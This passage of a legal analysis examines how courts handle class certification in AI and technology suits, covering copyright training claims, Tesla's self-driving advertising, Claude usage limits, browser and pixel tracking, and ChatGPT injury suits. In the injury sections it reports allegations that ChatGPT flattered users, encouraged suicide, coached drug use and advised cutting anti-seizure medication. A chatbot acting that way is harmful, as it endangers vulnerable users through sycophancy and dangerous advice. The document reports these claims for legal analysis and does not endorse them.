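Google and the lead lawyers for the authors and artists opposed the textbook authors' request on October 19, before Judge Lee had ruled on class certification, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026). The lead lawyers suggested postponing the request until 60 days after that ruling. Google said the textbook authors' own points showed why ownership, licenses and damages must be proved work by work. Lee has scheduled a hearing on the request for January 6, 2027.

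### Chang's case against most copyright classes

Cindy Chang, then a law student at New York University, argued in a fall 2025 note that judges cannot properly certify most AI copyright classes seeking actual damages (compensation for proven losses). Chang's main reason is that training data are usually secret and enormous, so plaintiffs often cannot show which works a company used. Some class members may also have lost nothing, and ownership and losses differ from work to work. Chang doubts that the sampling allowed in *Tyson* would help, because liability for actual damages in copyright depends on facts about each work, whereas the meatpackers in that case worked under one pay policy.

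Statutory damages would avoid much of this, but Chang thinks only a few well-resourced classes could use them. Registration costs $65 for a typical work, so a songwriter who registered 100 songs one at a time would pay $6,500.

Chang proposes that judges certify issue classes to decide whether a company's training method infringes copyright, leaving individual losses for later. Chang also suggests that judges appoint special masters with technical expertise to supervise the exchange of evidence and advise on who belongs in a class.

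*Bartz* supports Chang's reasoning more than Chang's forecast. Chang's note says that no court had yet decided on certification in an AI copyright case, but Alsup had certified a class that July. The class he certified fits the exception for statutory damages, and the excluded authors support Chang's concern about registration. But an exception that covers 482,460 works and produces $1.5 billion is hardly marginal. Chang also assumed that outsiders could not learn what was in the training data, but Anthropic had kept both the pirated files and a catalog of them.

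*Bartz* shows a risk that the proposed issue classes pose to authors. If Alsup had certified a class to decide whether training was fair use, his ruling would have bound every author in it who had not opted out. He ruled before certification, so the loss on training bound only the named plaintiffs, and other authors can still argue the point before other judges. Chang rightly presents finality as an advantage to defendants, who would otherwise face the same question repeatedly.

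The suggestion about special masters looks more useful, particularly in the Google case. An expert who answered to Lee could examine the training data and report whether anyone can reconstruct a list of works. The *Bartz* settlement has a special master, but only to settle disputes between people claiming the same book.

### Many small contributions

A court could ask what the developer gained instead of what each author lost. Wilf-Townsend illustrates this form of unjust enrichment with minor authors whose works each contribute very little to a model. Suppose a company trains on 200,000 little-known books. Removing any one book would make no measurable difference, but removing all of them would make the model worth $20 million less. An author suing alone could show no gain to recover, while the whole group could show a gain of $20 million, or $100 per author.

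The evidence in *Bartz* suggests that such a collective gain can exist. When Anthropic stopped training on pirated books, it saw what it called a "performance hit" in its models and looked for books of similar quality to make up the difference. An expert could try to measure the effect by training one model with the books and another without them, though this would be expensive for a large model.

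A class action cannot give its members rights they would not have alone, as the patients in *Wit* found. Copyright owners can already claim profits that a company made from infringing their work, but each author would still have to connect some profit to that author's book. The claim would probably need a change in liability law that let courts measure the gain for the group and divide it among the members. It would also fail before any judge who agreed with Alsup that training is fair use, since the company would then be entitled to keep the gain.

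### Why output claims are harder

A model is more likely to memorize and repeat a famous speech that appears on thousands of websites than a novel that appears once in its training data, although it can sometimes repeat very unusual texts too. Proof that it can recite one class member's book is therefore weak evidence that it can recite another's.

Most outputs are not exact copies, so courts must also ask whether they are too similar to the original works. Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself. If a chatbot writes a detective story that resembles a novel, a jury has to compare the two and decide whether the chatbot copied protected expression or just the conventions of detective stories. The verdict on that novel is little help in deciding a claim about another.

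The user's wording also affects whether a model reproduces protected text. Someone who pastes in the first page of a novel and asks for the second is much more likely to get a copy than someone who asks for a story about a lost dog. Even the same prompt can produce different outputs. If a prompt produces a protected passage 2% of the time and ten people send it, the chance that at least one of them receives the passage is about 18%. If 500 people send it, at least one almost certainly will. Whether the model has ever copied a given book for a customer thus depends partly on how many people asked. An expert who sends the prompt hundreds of times can show that the model is able to produce the passage, but the developer can reply that no customer ever saw it.

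Artists suing Meta have faced a similar objection in a case that doesn't involve varying AI outputs. In *Cook v. Meta Platforms*, they allege that Meta illegally let other companies use their art in advertisements on its platforms. Meta's policies may be common to the whole class, but each advertisement involves a particular work and a particular alleged copy.

At a hearing on July 9, 2026, Martínez-Olguín said she was inclined to refuse certification. Daily Journal's *Meta poised to defeat class certification in copyright suit* (2026) reported that she doubted common issues outweighed the questions about each advertisement. Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* reported that she was also concerned about commonality and typicality, two threshold requirements. Eleven days later she approved the *Bartz* settlement. The contrast fits the difference between one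 company's downloads and thousands of separate advertisements, although the two cases are not perfectly comparable because Alsup had already certified the *Bartz* class and Anthropic no longer opposed it.

A narrower class based on outputs might still work. Anthropic needed a way to match Claude's output against known copyrighted works and block any copies. Similar software could search a developer's stored conversations for long passages that match registered books word for word. The search would produce a list of works, like the one in *Bartz*, and their owners could seek statutory damages if they had registered in time. The class would depend on the developer having kept the conversations, and it would exclude authors who complain that a chatbot imitates them without copying their words.

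## Advertising and consent: Tesla buyers, Chrome users and Meta users

A customer who sues over a false advertisement usually has to show that the advertisement reached them (exposure) and influenced their decision to buy (reliance). Both can differ from one customer to the next. Consent can also differ in privacy suits. When users say a company secretly collected their data, the company replies that they consented, and that may depend on which notices each of them read. In 2025 and 2026 judges, mostly in California, certified some of these classes and declined to certify others, depending largely on whether the company gave everyone the same message.

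### What Tesla told its buyers

In October 2016 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for "Level 5" autonomy, meaning that it could eventually operate without a driver. Tesla kept versions of this claim on its website until August 2024. It also sold an optional package called Full Self-Driving. Thomas LoSavio paid $3,000 for it in early 2017, plus $5,000 for a more modest package, Enhanced Autopilot. His car never became driverless, and in 2024 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers in some cars whose owners had bought Full Self-Driving.

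LoSavio sued for fraud, negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection laws. LoSavio relied on the claim about hardware and on Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. In 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California certified the case, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, as a class action.

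Nobody had a record of which buyers had seen the hardware claim, so Lin inferred who had seen it from how Tesla sells cars. Tesla does not advertise on television or use independent dealers, and the Autopilot page on its website was the main, and usually the only, source of written information about the package. Lin thought it reasonable to conclude that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars would read the seller's description first. She compared the page to a product label, which courts often assume buyers have seen.

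Tesla responded that of the more than 11 million people who visited its site in December 2019, only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page. Lin replied that most visitors were not buying Full Self-Driving, so the figures were little help in judging what buyers had seen. If 2,000 people had bought the package that month, the 14,000 visitors could have included all of them. The figures also left out people who used ad blockers and visits to the pages for individual models, which had carried the same claim. Her inference that buyers saw the claim is sensible, but it probably covers some who decided after a ride in a friend's car.

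The cross-country prediction failed the same test. Musk had made it four times, once at a press conference and three times on Twitter. His account had more than 200 million followers, but about 300 people engaged with the 2017 post and about 2,000 with the 2019 post. There was no evidence that the prediction had ever appeared on Tesla's website. Lin would not assume that nearly every buyer had come across it.

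One damages class covers people who bought the package between October 20, 2016, when the Autopilot page went up, and May 19, 2017, when Tesla began requiring arbitration. The other covers people who bought it from then until July 31, 2024, just before the claim was removed, and who opted out of arbitration. Members of either class must have bought or leased the car in California or live there now.

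### Questions Lin could answer once

Under California law, a statement is material if a reasonable person would consider it important when deciding what to buy. Plaintiffs who prove that a company made a material false statement to the whole class do not have to prove each member's reliance separately. Tesla pointed to a few customers who had dismissed the hardware claim as sales talk. Lin thought their opinions were irrelevant because the test concerns a reasonable buyer.

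She excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, since features such as automatic parking do not need a car that can drive itself. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that this was the only proposed class she refused. These buyers could have read the same sentence on the same page as everyone else, but it had less to do with what they were buying.

Tesla also argued that its warnings had corrected any false impression. It had stated on its website that self-driving would depend on testing and regulatory approval, and its manuals described the system as driver assistance. Lin found that neither contradicted the impression, because a buyer could believe that the hardware was ready and only regulators were delaying self-driving, and the manuals described what the car could do at the time. Many plaintiffs had sued years after buying, and Tesla wanted a separate inquiry into why each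 had waited. Lin replied that the statement about regulatory approval might have lulled all of them in the same way, although Tesla had never applied for that approval in California.

For damages, the plaintiffs' expert proposed subtracting the value of what each buyer received from what the buyer paid. The plaintiffs say that value was zero and want full refunds. The method measures only the loss caused by the false claim, as *Comcast* requires. Tesla insists that the package was worth something, but Lin thought the court could settle that dispute for everyone.

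The judge also certified a class under Rule 23(b)(2) to seek an order stopping Tesla from making the hardware claim until it is true. That class covers only members who would consider buying the package again, since an order about future advertising would not help the others.

### Why the cars' driving did not matter

One car might handle a dry suburban street without help, while another with the same software needs its driver to take over in heavy snow. Lin did not have to compare them, because the plaintiffs had paid for cars with the hardware to drive themselves. If neither car has that hardware, Tesla misled both owners.

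Differences in hardware, which Tesla upgraded several times, could have hurt the class. Tesla argued that the claim might be false for one version and true for another. The plaintiffs' expert, Vince Socci, testified that all the versions shared certain limits, including sensors that perform poorly in bad weather. Tesla offered no expert to contradict him. If Tesla had shown that its newest hardware was good enough, Lin could have removed the cars that had it or put them in a separate class. Tesla's records should show each car's hardware version, so she would still not have needed to examine individual journeys.

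In a suit over how a vehicle performs, owners of Ford's Super Duty trucks from model years 2005 to 2019 say that the steering wheel can shake violently. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit partly reversed the certification of their classes because the trial judge had not adequately examined whether the owners could prove the defect with common evidence (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Partially Reverses Certification of Classes Challenging Ford Trucks*, 2026). Tesla owners who claimed that the software drove badly would also have to show that common evidence could prove the defect, and the software's behavior also depends on the weather, the road and the latest update.

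Performance could still matter when the court calculates damages. Suppose a package cost $8,000 and the jury decides that the features Tesla did deliver were worth $3,000. If that is their market price, every buyer who paid $8,000 gets $5,000 back. If Tesla persuaded the court that the value depends on how much each owner used the features, damages would have to be calculated owner by owner. This risk seems modest, because an economist would probably use the market price. Because the class avoids the question of performance, it can recover no more than its members paid. An owner hurt in a crash would need a separate claim.

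### Claude's advertised usage limits

Anthropic now faces a similar suit over its chatbot, Claude. It advertised two subscription tiers, Max 5x and Max 20x, as offering "5x or 20x more usage." In *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), filed in June, a subscriber alleges that customers received less than that. The complaint calls Anthropic's website a "black box" because it doesn't meaningfully explain how the company calculates usage. Anthropic told the court that subscribers were ignoring what it had actually promised, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

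On November 6, 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse dismissed some of the claims and kept others. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the surviving claims include the key ones about the advertised multiples. Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading," a lenient standard that applies before anyone has produced evidence. Tse has not yet considered class certification.

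Exposure should be easier to prove than it was for Tesla, because the number is part of the plan's name. Usage could vary a good deal, since one subscriber may send short questions and another long documents. But if a plan sold as 20 times the usual allowance provided only 12 times, it fell short for everybody who bought it, and the company's own meters should show the ratio. Anthropic could object that some subscribers never came near their limit and so lost nothing. Plaintiffs could reply, following the theory used against Tesla, that those subscribers still paid for a larger allowance than they got.

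### Chrome users and what each of them knew

The federal Wiretap Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) restrict the interception of people's communications without consent. Consent can be express, as when someone accepts terms that describe the practice, or implied, when the circumstances show that the person knew what was happening. Implied consent can defeat a class, as it did in an early suit over Gmail. The judge thought express consent might be a common question for two of the four proposed classes, but expected individual questions about consent to predominate overall, according to Taft's *Gmail Data Privacy Class Done In By Predominance*.

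In *Calhoun v. Google*, people who used the Chrome browser without syncing it with their Google accounts said that Google had collected their data after promising not to. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled for Google, finding that its general privacy policies had disclosed the collection. The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2024, holding that the right question was whether a reasonable user reading the policies would think they were consenting. It sent that question back for a trial if the judge certified a class.

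The plaintiffs then proposed a class of all Google account holders who had used Chrome in this way since September 2018 and had accepted Google's US terms before October 2023. In June 2025, Gonzalez Rogers decided that implied consent would "overwhelm the damages claims," according to Reuters' *Judge rejects class action for Google privacy lawsuit* (2025). Google had argued that users could have learned about the collection from many different disclosures, and she agreed that a court would have to ask, case by case, whether users had understood and accepted it. She also refused to certify either a class seeking only a court order or an issue class, according to Midpage's *Calhoun v. Google LLC*.

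The dispute is over what implied consent means. If it depends on what each person knew, Gonzalez Rogers was right to worry, because a user who had read a news story about Chrome's data collection and kept browsing differs from one who had not. If it depends on what a reasonable person would have understood, a jury can decide it once from the same documents. The plaintiffs made the second argument when they asked for an immediate appeal, and added that other judges in the same district had resolved implied consent for a whole class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome Users Want New Look At Class Certification Denial*. They learned in October 2025 that they would not get that appeal, so the disagreement remains.

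Which judge hears the case therefore matters. MLex's *Google defeats class certification in US privacy suit over Chrome data collection* (2025) reported that *Calhoun* was the third major privacy suit over Chrome in which Gonzalez Rogers refused to certify classwide claims for this reason. The other two concerned the browser's "Incognito" mode and Google's system for auctioning advertising space.

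### The Google users who won $425 million

In *Rodriguez v. Google*, a different judge in the same district allowed a class to go to trial, and in 2025 the jury awarded it $425 million. The members had all switched off an account setting called Web & App Activity. They said Google still kept collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps. Their lawyers asked for $147 million in fees. In August 2026 the judge indicated he would award less, but still "within that realm," according to Law360's *Google Users' Atty Fee To Be In 'Realm' Of $147M, Judge Says*.

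Everyone in the class had turned off the same switch, so a jury could decide for the whole class what a reasonable person would understand that to mean. In *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc.*, a suit over a period-tracking app, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found common proof workable because users had seen the same privacy promises.

The Chrome users could make a similar argument, because they too had declined a feature that would have shared their data. Switching a setting off is perhaps clearer evidence that a user did not consent than never turning one on. But that difference seems too small to explain why one group won $425 million and the Chrome users could not proceed as a class. The judges' views of implied consent probably mattered at least as much.

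### Cookies and people nobody can name

Sometimes a company never learns who its users are. Magnite, an advertising technology firm, placed a cookie on people's browsers that gave each browser a code called a "khaos ID." Magnite used it to collect search terms, clicks, location and device details, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The plaintiffs in *Lewis v. Magnite* proposed two California classes and a nationwide one. On July 20, 2026, a federal court in Los Angeles refused to certify any of them.

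The only common question the judge found was whether the cookie counted as a "pen register," a device that records whom someone communicates with but not what they say. The other important questions were individual, according to *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification* (Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen, 2026). Magnite had only the codes, so a person had to find the cookie on their own browser and send in the code before Magnite could look up its records. People had encountered the cookie on many unrelated websites, each with its own privacy policy and cookie banner, so the court would have to retrace each person's browsing to decide who had consented. The plaintiffs also had no common way to show who had suffered a concrete injury or to calculate damages.

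Capital One defeated class certification in June 2026 in a case over tracking code on its own website. FBT Gibbons' *Three Keys to Defeating Class Certification in Pixel Cases* reports that Capital One had published several privacy disclosures. Visitors to the same website may therefore not all have seen the same ones. To decide express consent, the court would have needed to know which disclosures each class member had seen. To decide implied consent, it would also have needed to know whether the member understood them.

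Plaintiffs also have to prove that they themselves were tracked. In September 2026 a federal court in northern California refused to certify a class of visitors to the website of Rack Room Shoes, a retailer that used Meta's cookies, and dismissed the case. The named plaintiffs could not show that Meta had received their own communications, and the judge would not infer it because too many factors affect whether tracking code runs and what it captures. Another California judge rejected common evidence against Planned Parenthood as "speculation and conjecture," according to Law360's *Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row*.

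*Doe v. Adventist Health System/West* had the opposite outcome because the plaintiffs had better evidence on both points. Adventist, a hospital company, had put tracking code from Google and Meta on a patient portal and a health-risk questionnaire. Patients had to log in to the portal, and Adventist kept the contact details of people who completed the questionnaire, so it knew who they all were. The plaintiffs also offered evidence that the code sent the same basic information whenever a patient used the portal, and that it operated "deterministically" when someone submitted the questionnaire. In July 2026 the California Court of Appeal held that a court could use common proof to decide whether these transmissions broke the law, and reversed the trial court's refusal to certify the class.

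The same kind of proof could work against a company that secretly sent chatbot conversations to advertisers, however much the replies varied.

### Meta and patients' health data

On October 30, 2026, Judge William Orrick of the federal court in San Francisco certified four classes of Facebook users in a suit against Meta. Hospitals and doctors had installed the Meta Pixel, a piece of code that tracks visitors, on their websites. The plaintiffs say that its default settings sent Meta private health information for most of the period, and that Meta never told health care providers to change them. Richards (2026), in *Judge certifies four classes in Meta Pixel health data class action*, sets out the classes, which reach back to June 2018:

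| Class | What happened to its members |
|---|---|
| Button clicks | Meta received their clicks to log in, book appointments, pay bills or use diagnostic buttons |
| Health information | Meta received messages identifying their doctor, condition or treatment |
| Prescription drugs | They had a prescription for a drug and communicated with that drug's website |
| Device intrusion | Their device received a Meta cookie or ran Meta's code on a provider's website |

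At a hearing in June, Meta argued that several problems ruled out a class. The plaintiffs' lawyer Andre Mura answered that every member had reasonably expected health care providers not to share medical information tied to their identity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Calls Class Treatment in Health Data Pixel Suit Improper* (2026). Orrick rejected Meta's arguments against predominance, Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reported.

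The facts suggest why the patients did better than the people tracked by Magnite. They allege that Meta matched the data to Facebook accounts, so Meta may be able to name them. They also rely on a promise Meta made to its users, whichever hospital they visited, that it would take data only from partners with the legal right to share it. The hospitals' privacy notices may have differed, but few patients would expect a hospital to send Facebook their diagnosis, so implied consent is hard to argue.

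Orrick made the plaintiffs narrow the device class to exclude two Meta tools that they agreed had never affected users' devices. In March 2026, however, another judge in the same district refused to certify a class over the same Pixel on tax-filing websites such as H&R Block's, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Meta. Those plaintiffs had defined their classes by the browsing data in Meta's own database, so records of the collection are not enough by themselves to get a class certified.

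### When a chatbot writes the advertisement

On balance, these rulings suggest that a class can survive large differences in how a product behaves if the claim rests on one statement that nearly every member encountered when deciding whether to buy or consent, and if the legal test is how a reasonable person would have understood it. Certification becomes much harder when members encountered different statements, or when the judge thinks each person's actual knowledge matters. Good records can make up for some variation in what members were told, because a court can use them to identify people who received the same message.

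Suppose a carmaker replaces its web page with a chatbot that answers buyers' questions, and 10,000 people buy an $8,000 self-driving package after talking to it. The company keeps the transcripts, which look like this:

| What the chatbot wrote about the hardware | Buyers |
|---|---|
| It is ready for driverless travel | 5,500 |
| It is ready, but for now a driver must supervise | 1,500 |
| It may need an upgrade | 1,000 |
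| Nothing | 2,000 |

Lin's inference would not work here, because 3,000 of the 10,000 buyers never received the false claim. The plaintiffs would have to use the transcripts to limit the class to the 7,000 people whose chatbot answers described the hardware as ready. Those transcripts are better proof of exposure than anything the Tesla buyers had. The 1,500 who also read about supervision could probably stay, since Lin saw no conflict between a warning about what a car can do today and a promise about its hardware. The company would dispute borderline wording, but a judge could let it challenge particular transcripts, much as Alsup let Anthropic challenge entries on the list of books.

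Transcripts also preserve what customers wrote, a record Tesla did not have for the people who read its website. One buyer may have typed that she only wanted help with parking, which would put her in a similar position to the people who bought Enhanced Autopilot. Another may have replied that he didn't believe what he was told but liked gadgets. Under California's reasonable-person test, his disbelief would not matter. Where the law requires each buyer to have actually relied on the statement, the company could use his reply as evidence against him and search thousands of other conversations for similar remarks.

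If the carmaker had deleted the transcripts, the plaintiffs would have to infer exposure from how often the chatbot makes the claim. Suppose an expert finds that it does so in 60% of conversations and that buyers typically had three before paying. If those conversations were independent, 94% of buyers would have received the claim at least once (1 − 0.4³), close to Lin's "almost all." But a buyer who asks about parking once will probably ask about it again, so the conversations are not independent and the true share would be lower. The expert would need to simulate realistic buyers, and the carmaker would certainly attack the simulation.

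Now suppose a million people use the chatbot, and the company promises on the sign-up screen not to share their conversations but shares them with advertisers anyway. In some chats the bot repeats the promise, and in others it writes that advertisers may see the data. The company could argue that some users knew and consented, as Google did in *Calhoun*, and there could be thousands of different disclosures. The plaintiffs' best response would be to exclude from the class anyone who asked the chatbot about data. If 30,000 people did, the other 970,000 saw only the sign-up screen and are in much the same position as the users of the period-tracking app.

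That works only if most users never ask the chatbot about privacy. A company whose chatbot explained the privacy policy to each user in different words would have a better argument against a class than a company that showed every user the same notice. Judges could discourage this by holding the company to its written promise unless it can show that a particular user received a clear correction. Because consent is a defense, it is reasonable to expect the company to search its own transcripts for those corrections.

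## Deaths and injuries after chatbot conversations: separate suits handled together

Unlike Tesla's buyers, who could keep their cars' driving out of the case, a family whose child died after months of talking to a chatbot cannot leave out the conversations, because they are usually the best evidence that the chatbot played a part. Each user's conversations and life outside them were different, so families have sued one by one, and judges have grouped the suits for the early stages. The psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least ten known suits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025. By December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

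### The suits and the alleged defects

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company designed the characters to seem human and that they kept children talking without proper safeguards. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. She was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas a character expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

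Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They claim that ChatGPT began as his homework assistant and went on to encourage him to take his life, according to Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach': Parents sue OpenAI for ChatGPT’s role in son’s death* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* summarizes their complaint, which also alleges that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used this ability to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

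Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic." A sycophantic model agrees with users and flatters them too readily.

When these plaintiffs asked a court to group the cases, their lawyers listed the features they consider defective: ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, echoed users' emotions, pushed them to continue the conversation and was available at any hour. All the cases concerned GPT-4o and harm from April 2025 onward. OpenAI made these design choices once, for everyone, so they are the kind of upstream conduct that suits a class action.

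OpenAI also raises some of the same defenses in many cases. It argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules of product liability. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free speech defense in that suit.

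### One design, many different harms

The harms differ from suit to suit far more than the chatbot's design does. *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that the parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose say ChatGPT acted as a "drug coach." Another family says it drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). An expert on flattery and emotional dependence could help the Raines a great deal but would be much less useful to the family in the epilepsy case, whose complaint is mainly about bad medical advice.

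Medical history matters too. A California man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). OpenAI could answer that his illness would have taken the same course without the chatbot. That argument would be harder to make about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

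Even one user's conversations can raise separate questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Her estate sued in state court, and his sued in federal court. Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state suit because he doubted that the state suit would resolve everything. ChatGPT may have contributed to one death without causing the other.

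Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. Families of people shot in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say OpenAI should have reported the shooter after flagging her account for planning gun violence (Michigan Public (2026)). Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that the company's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the police. The firm says the families filed seven suits in April and 30 more in September. These plaintiffs have more in common than ChatGPT's users do, because the same decisions about one account preceded all their losses. Whether a warning would have stopped the attack probably has much the same answer for all of them, although each family's loss is different.

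Transcripts help with the individual questions. A user's account may contain everything the chatbot wrote, whereas a smoker's family has no record of every cigarette. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Mathias Habib's father says the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia," its Greek equivalent, appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The family has to prove what ChatGPT wrote to Mathias, not that it would write the same thing again, so random variation is a smaller obstacle than it first seems. OpenAI can use the same transcripts to point to warnings the user ignored or troubles that began before the chats. One user's transcript does not settle what happened to another user.

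### Why injuries rarely become a damages class

The asbestos settlement in *Amchem* failed partly because the victims' medical histories differed. *Castano v. American Tobacco* (5th Cir. 1996) is closer to the chatbot claims because the alleged injury was dependence on a product. A trial judge in New Orleans had certified a nationwide class of nicotine-dependent smokers. They alleged that cigarette companies had hidden nicotine's addictiveness and adjusted its level to keep people smoking. The judge planned to hold one trial on the companies' conduct and decide each smoker's injury, reliance and compensation later.

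The appeals court reversed because the trial judge had not examined how the states' laws differed or worked out how the later trials would run. If each smoker had to prove reliance on the companies' silence, deciding the individual questions might take far more work than the common trial. The judges also worried that no one had yet tried such claims individually, so it was unclear which issues would matter most. They thought that a huge class might force the companies to settle an untested claim, and that each smoker had enough at stake to sue alone.

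Most of this applies to chatbots. State laws differ on when a suicide breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's wrong and a death, so the same transcript could support a claim in one state but not in another. The claims are also new. A wrongful death claim can be worth millions of dollars, so it rarely costs more to litigate than it could recover. One family may want a public trial and another a quiet settlement, and in a class action someone else would make that choice for them.

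Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to have drawn the same distinction. On October 13, 2026, a mother proposed a class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data. The next day, lawyers for four people filed separate suits over injuries and a death (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### How judges handle the suits instead

The usual substitute for a class action begins with coordinating the separate suits. In the federal courts, a panel of judges can send similar suits to a single judge for all pretrial proceedings, a procedure called multidistrict litigation, or MDL. California has a similar procedure, which Judge Stephen Murphy used in February 2026 to group twelve suits in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and the bank representing Adams' estate opposed it. The order paused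 all the cases until a new judge could take over, which set back families already well into their suits.

California courts also consider whether common questions predominate when deciding whether to coordinate suits, but they apply that test far more loosely than they would under Rule 23. In an earlier set of about 600 breast implant suits, a trial judge refused coordination because the implants, warnings and injuries all differed. The appeals court reversed because the lawyers could still gather evidence more efficiently together. Coordinated plaintiffs keep their own claims and lawyers, and the coordinating judge can separate a case that does not fit.

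Coordination lets the lawyers share the expensive work. Those who requested it expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for eight cases. If the shared work cost $10 million, eight plaintiffs would pay $1.25 million each, while 33 would pay about $303,000 each. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the suits, approved four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). He can also rule once for all the suits on shared legal questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product.

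The court then holds bellwether trials, which are full trials of a few suits that the judge and lawyers choose as representative. Each verdict binds only the parties to that suit, whereas in *Hilao* the court extended the results of a sample to the rest of the class. Both sides use the bellwether verdicts to estimate what the remaining claims are worth. The estimate can be poor if each side picks its strongest case, or if the defendant settles the cases it expects to lose.

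If the parties then agree to a large settlement, they often divide it with a grid, a table that gives each claim points for its severity and the strength of its evidence. Merck used a points system in its $4.85 billion settlement over the painkiller Vioxx in 2007. It took account of the injury, how long the patient had used the drug, and other risks such as smoking. A grid for chatbot claims might look like this, with an invented fund of $100 million:

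| Claim | People | Points each | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with clearly harmful replies in the transcript | 40 | 100 | $1,000,000 |
| Death, with an incomplete or ambiguous transcript | 60 | 40 | $400,000 |
| Hospital treatment, with clearly harmful replies | 150 | 20 | $200,000 |
| Hospital treatment, with a long earlier illness | 100 | 6 | $60,000 |

The claims add up to 10,000 points, so each point is worth $10,000 before lawyers' fees. The grid accounts for medical history and causation by discounting a claim, without deciding whether the chatbot caused the harm. Two families in the same row get the same amount even if a jury would have awarded one of them ten times as much. Unlike the claimants in *Hilao*, each family can refuse the offer and continue its suit.

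Another option is an issue class on whether GPT-4o's design was defective. Florida's cigarette litigation was similar. A jury found in 1999 that cigarettes were defective and that the companies had been negligent toward a class of Florida smokers. In 2006 the state's supreme court, in *Engle v. Liggett Group*, ended the class but let its members use those findings in their own suits. Thousands of people sued, and each still had to prove addiction, illness and loss. The trials went on for more than a decade.

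*Castano* rejected this use of issue classes unless the whole claim passes the predominance test, but the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI is based, is more lenient. The most promising class would be limited to minors who used GPT-4o over a given period, because one jury could decide whether the model's memory and flattery made it unreasonably dangerous for them. A single verdict on "ChatGPT's design" would not help much, since the plaintiffs in the overdose, epilepsy and Raines cases blame different parts of it. A class trial would also risk everyone's claim on one jury before any individual trial had tested the evidence.

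### What the social media trials show

The best test so far is the social media litigation. Young people and their families say Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat addicted the young users and damaged their mental health. Each user saw a personalized feed, so the companies could argue, as OpenAI can, that no two experiences were alike. The plaintiffs focused on features everyone received, such as endless feeds. This also helped them avoid Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

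Thousands of suits against social media companies went to two coordinating courts in California, one state and one federal. Before the first state trial began in Los Angeles in early 2026, Snap and TikTok settled with the plaintiff, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. In March, juries in California and New Mexico found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The New Mexico case was a suit by the state against Meta, not a bellwether. The federal judge scheduled a first trial for June 15. In Los Angeles, Meta faced a second trial with Snap, which had not faced a jury on these claims before (Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*).

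The Los Angeles verdict is good evidence that a jury can judge a personalized product by its shared design and then decide what it did to one person. It is much weaker evidence that coordinating separate suits can compensate everyone. If each trial took two months, a single courtroom would need more than 300 years to hear 2,000 of them. Coordination therefore depends on settlements, and Snap's and TikTok's early deals covered only one plaintiff.

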